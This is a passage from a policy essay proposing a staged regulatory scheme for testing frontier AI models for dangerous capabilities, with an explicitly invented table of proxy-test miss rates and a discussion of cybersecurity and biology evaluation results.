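1. **Set a risk level early.** Before training ends, the regulator estimates how likely the model is to be dangerous, separately for each serious risk. It relies on facts that developers have little reason to understate, such as general ability, and on whether the model is likely to exceed every model that has had a direct test.
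2. **Above the level, test directly.** The developer runs the most direct test or makes an infeasibility showing. While a trial is under way, it may release the model only with the protections that a bad result would require, and it may not publish the weights.
3. **Below the level, allow staging.** The developer may start with a proxy whose miss rate someone has demonstrated to be low enough. If the result is worrying or inconclusive, the model goes on to a direct test.
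4. **Check some of the cleared models.** The regulator picks a few models that passed the proxy and has independent testers run the direct test on them. Without this, a rising miss rate could go unnoticed.
5. **Let approvals expire.** An infeasibility showing lasts at most a year and a proxy's approval six months. Both end sooner if a substantially more capable model appears.

The invented example shows how strict the third step has to be. The last column gives the number of known dangerous models that a proxy would have to catch, with no misses, for evaluators to be 95% confident that it is good enough.

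| Chance that a model is dangerous | Highest miss rate at which staging is cheaper | Dangerous models the proxy must catch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 28% | 10 |
| 5% | 5.4% | 54 |
| 10% | 2.6% | 116 |
| 20% | 1.1% | 263 |

For likely dangerous models, nobody could assemble that many examples, so approval would depend almost entirely on the argument that the proxy task is necessary for the dangerous one. For models with a 1% chance of being dangerous, ten examples might be obtainable in cybersecurity, where several models have already completed simulated attacks. AISI's results give some idea of how the check would look. On its short, narrow tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 performed like Claude Opus 4.6, but on the full network attack it got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks but did worse than the weaker Sonnet 4.5 on the network attack. In both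 cases the narrow tasks made the model look more dangerous than the network attack did, which is the safer way for a first screen to be wrong.

Biology has no comparable set of examples, because none of the published uplift studies found a fivefold effect. Until one does, a regulator could exempt clearly weaker models from trials on the argument that they lack necessary knowledge, but would have to require trials for new flagship models.
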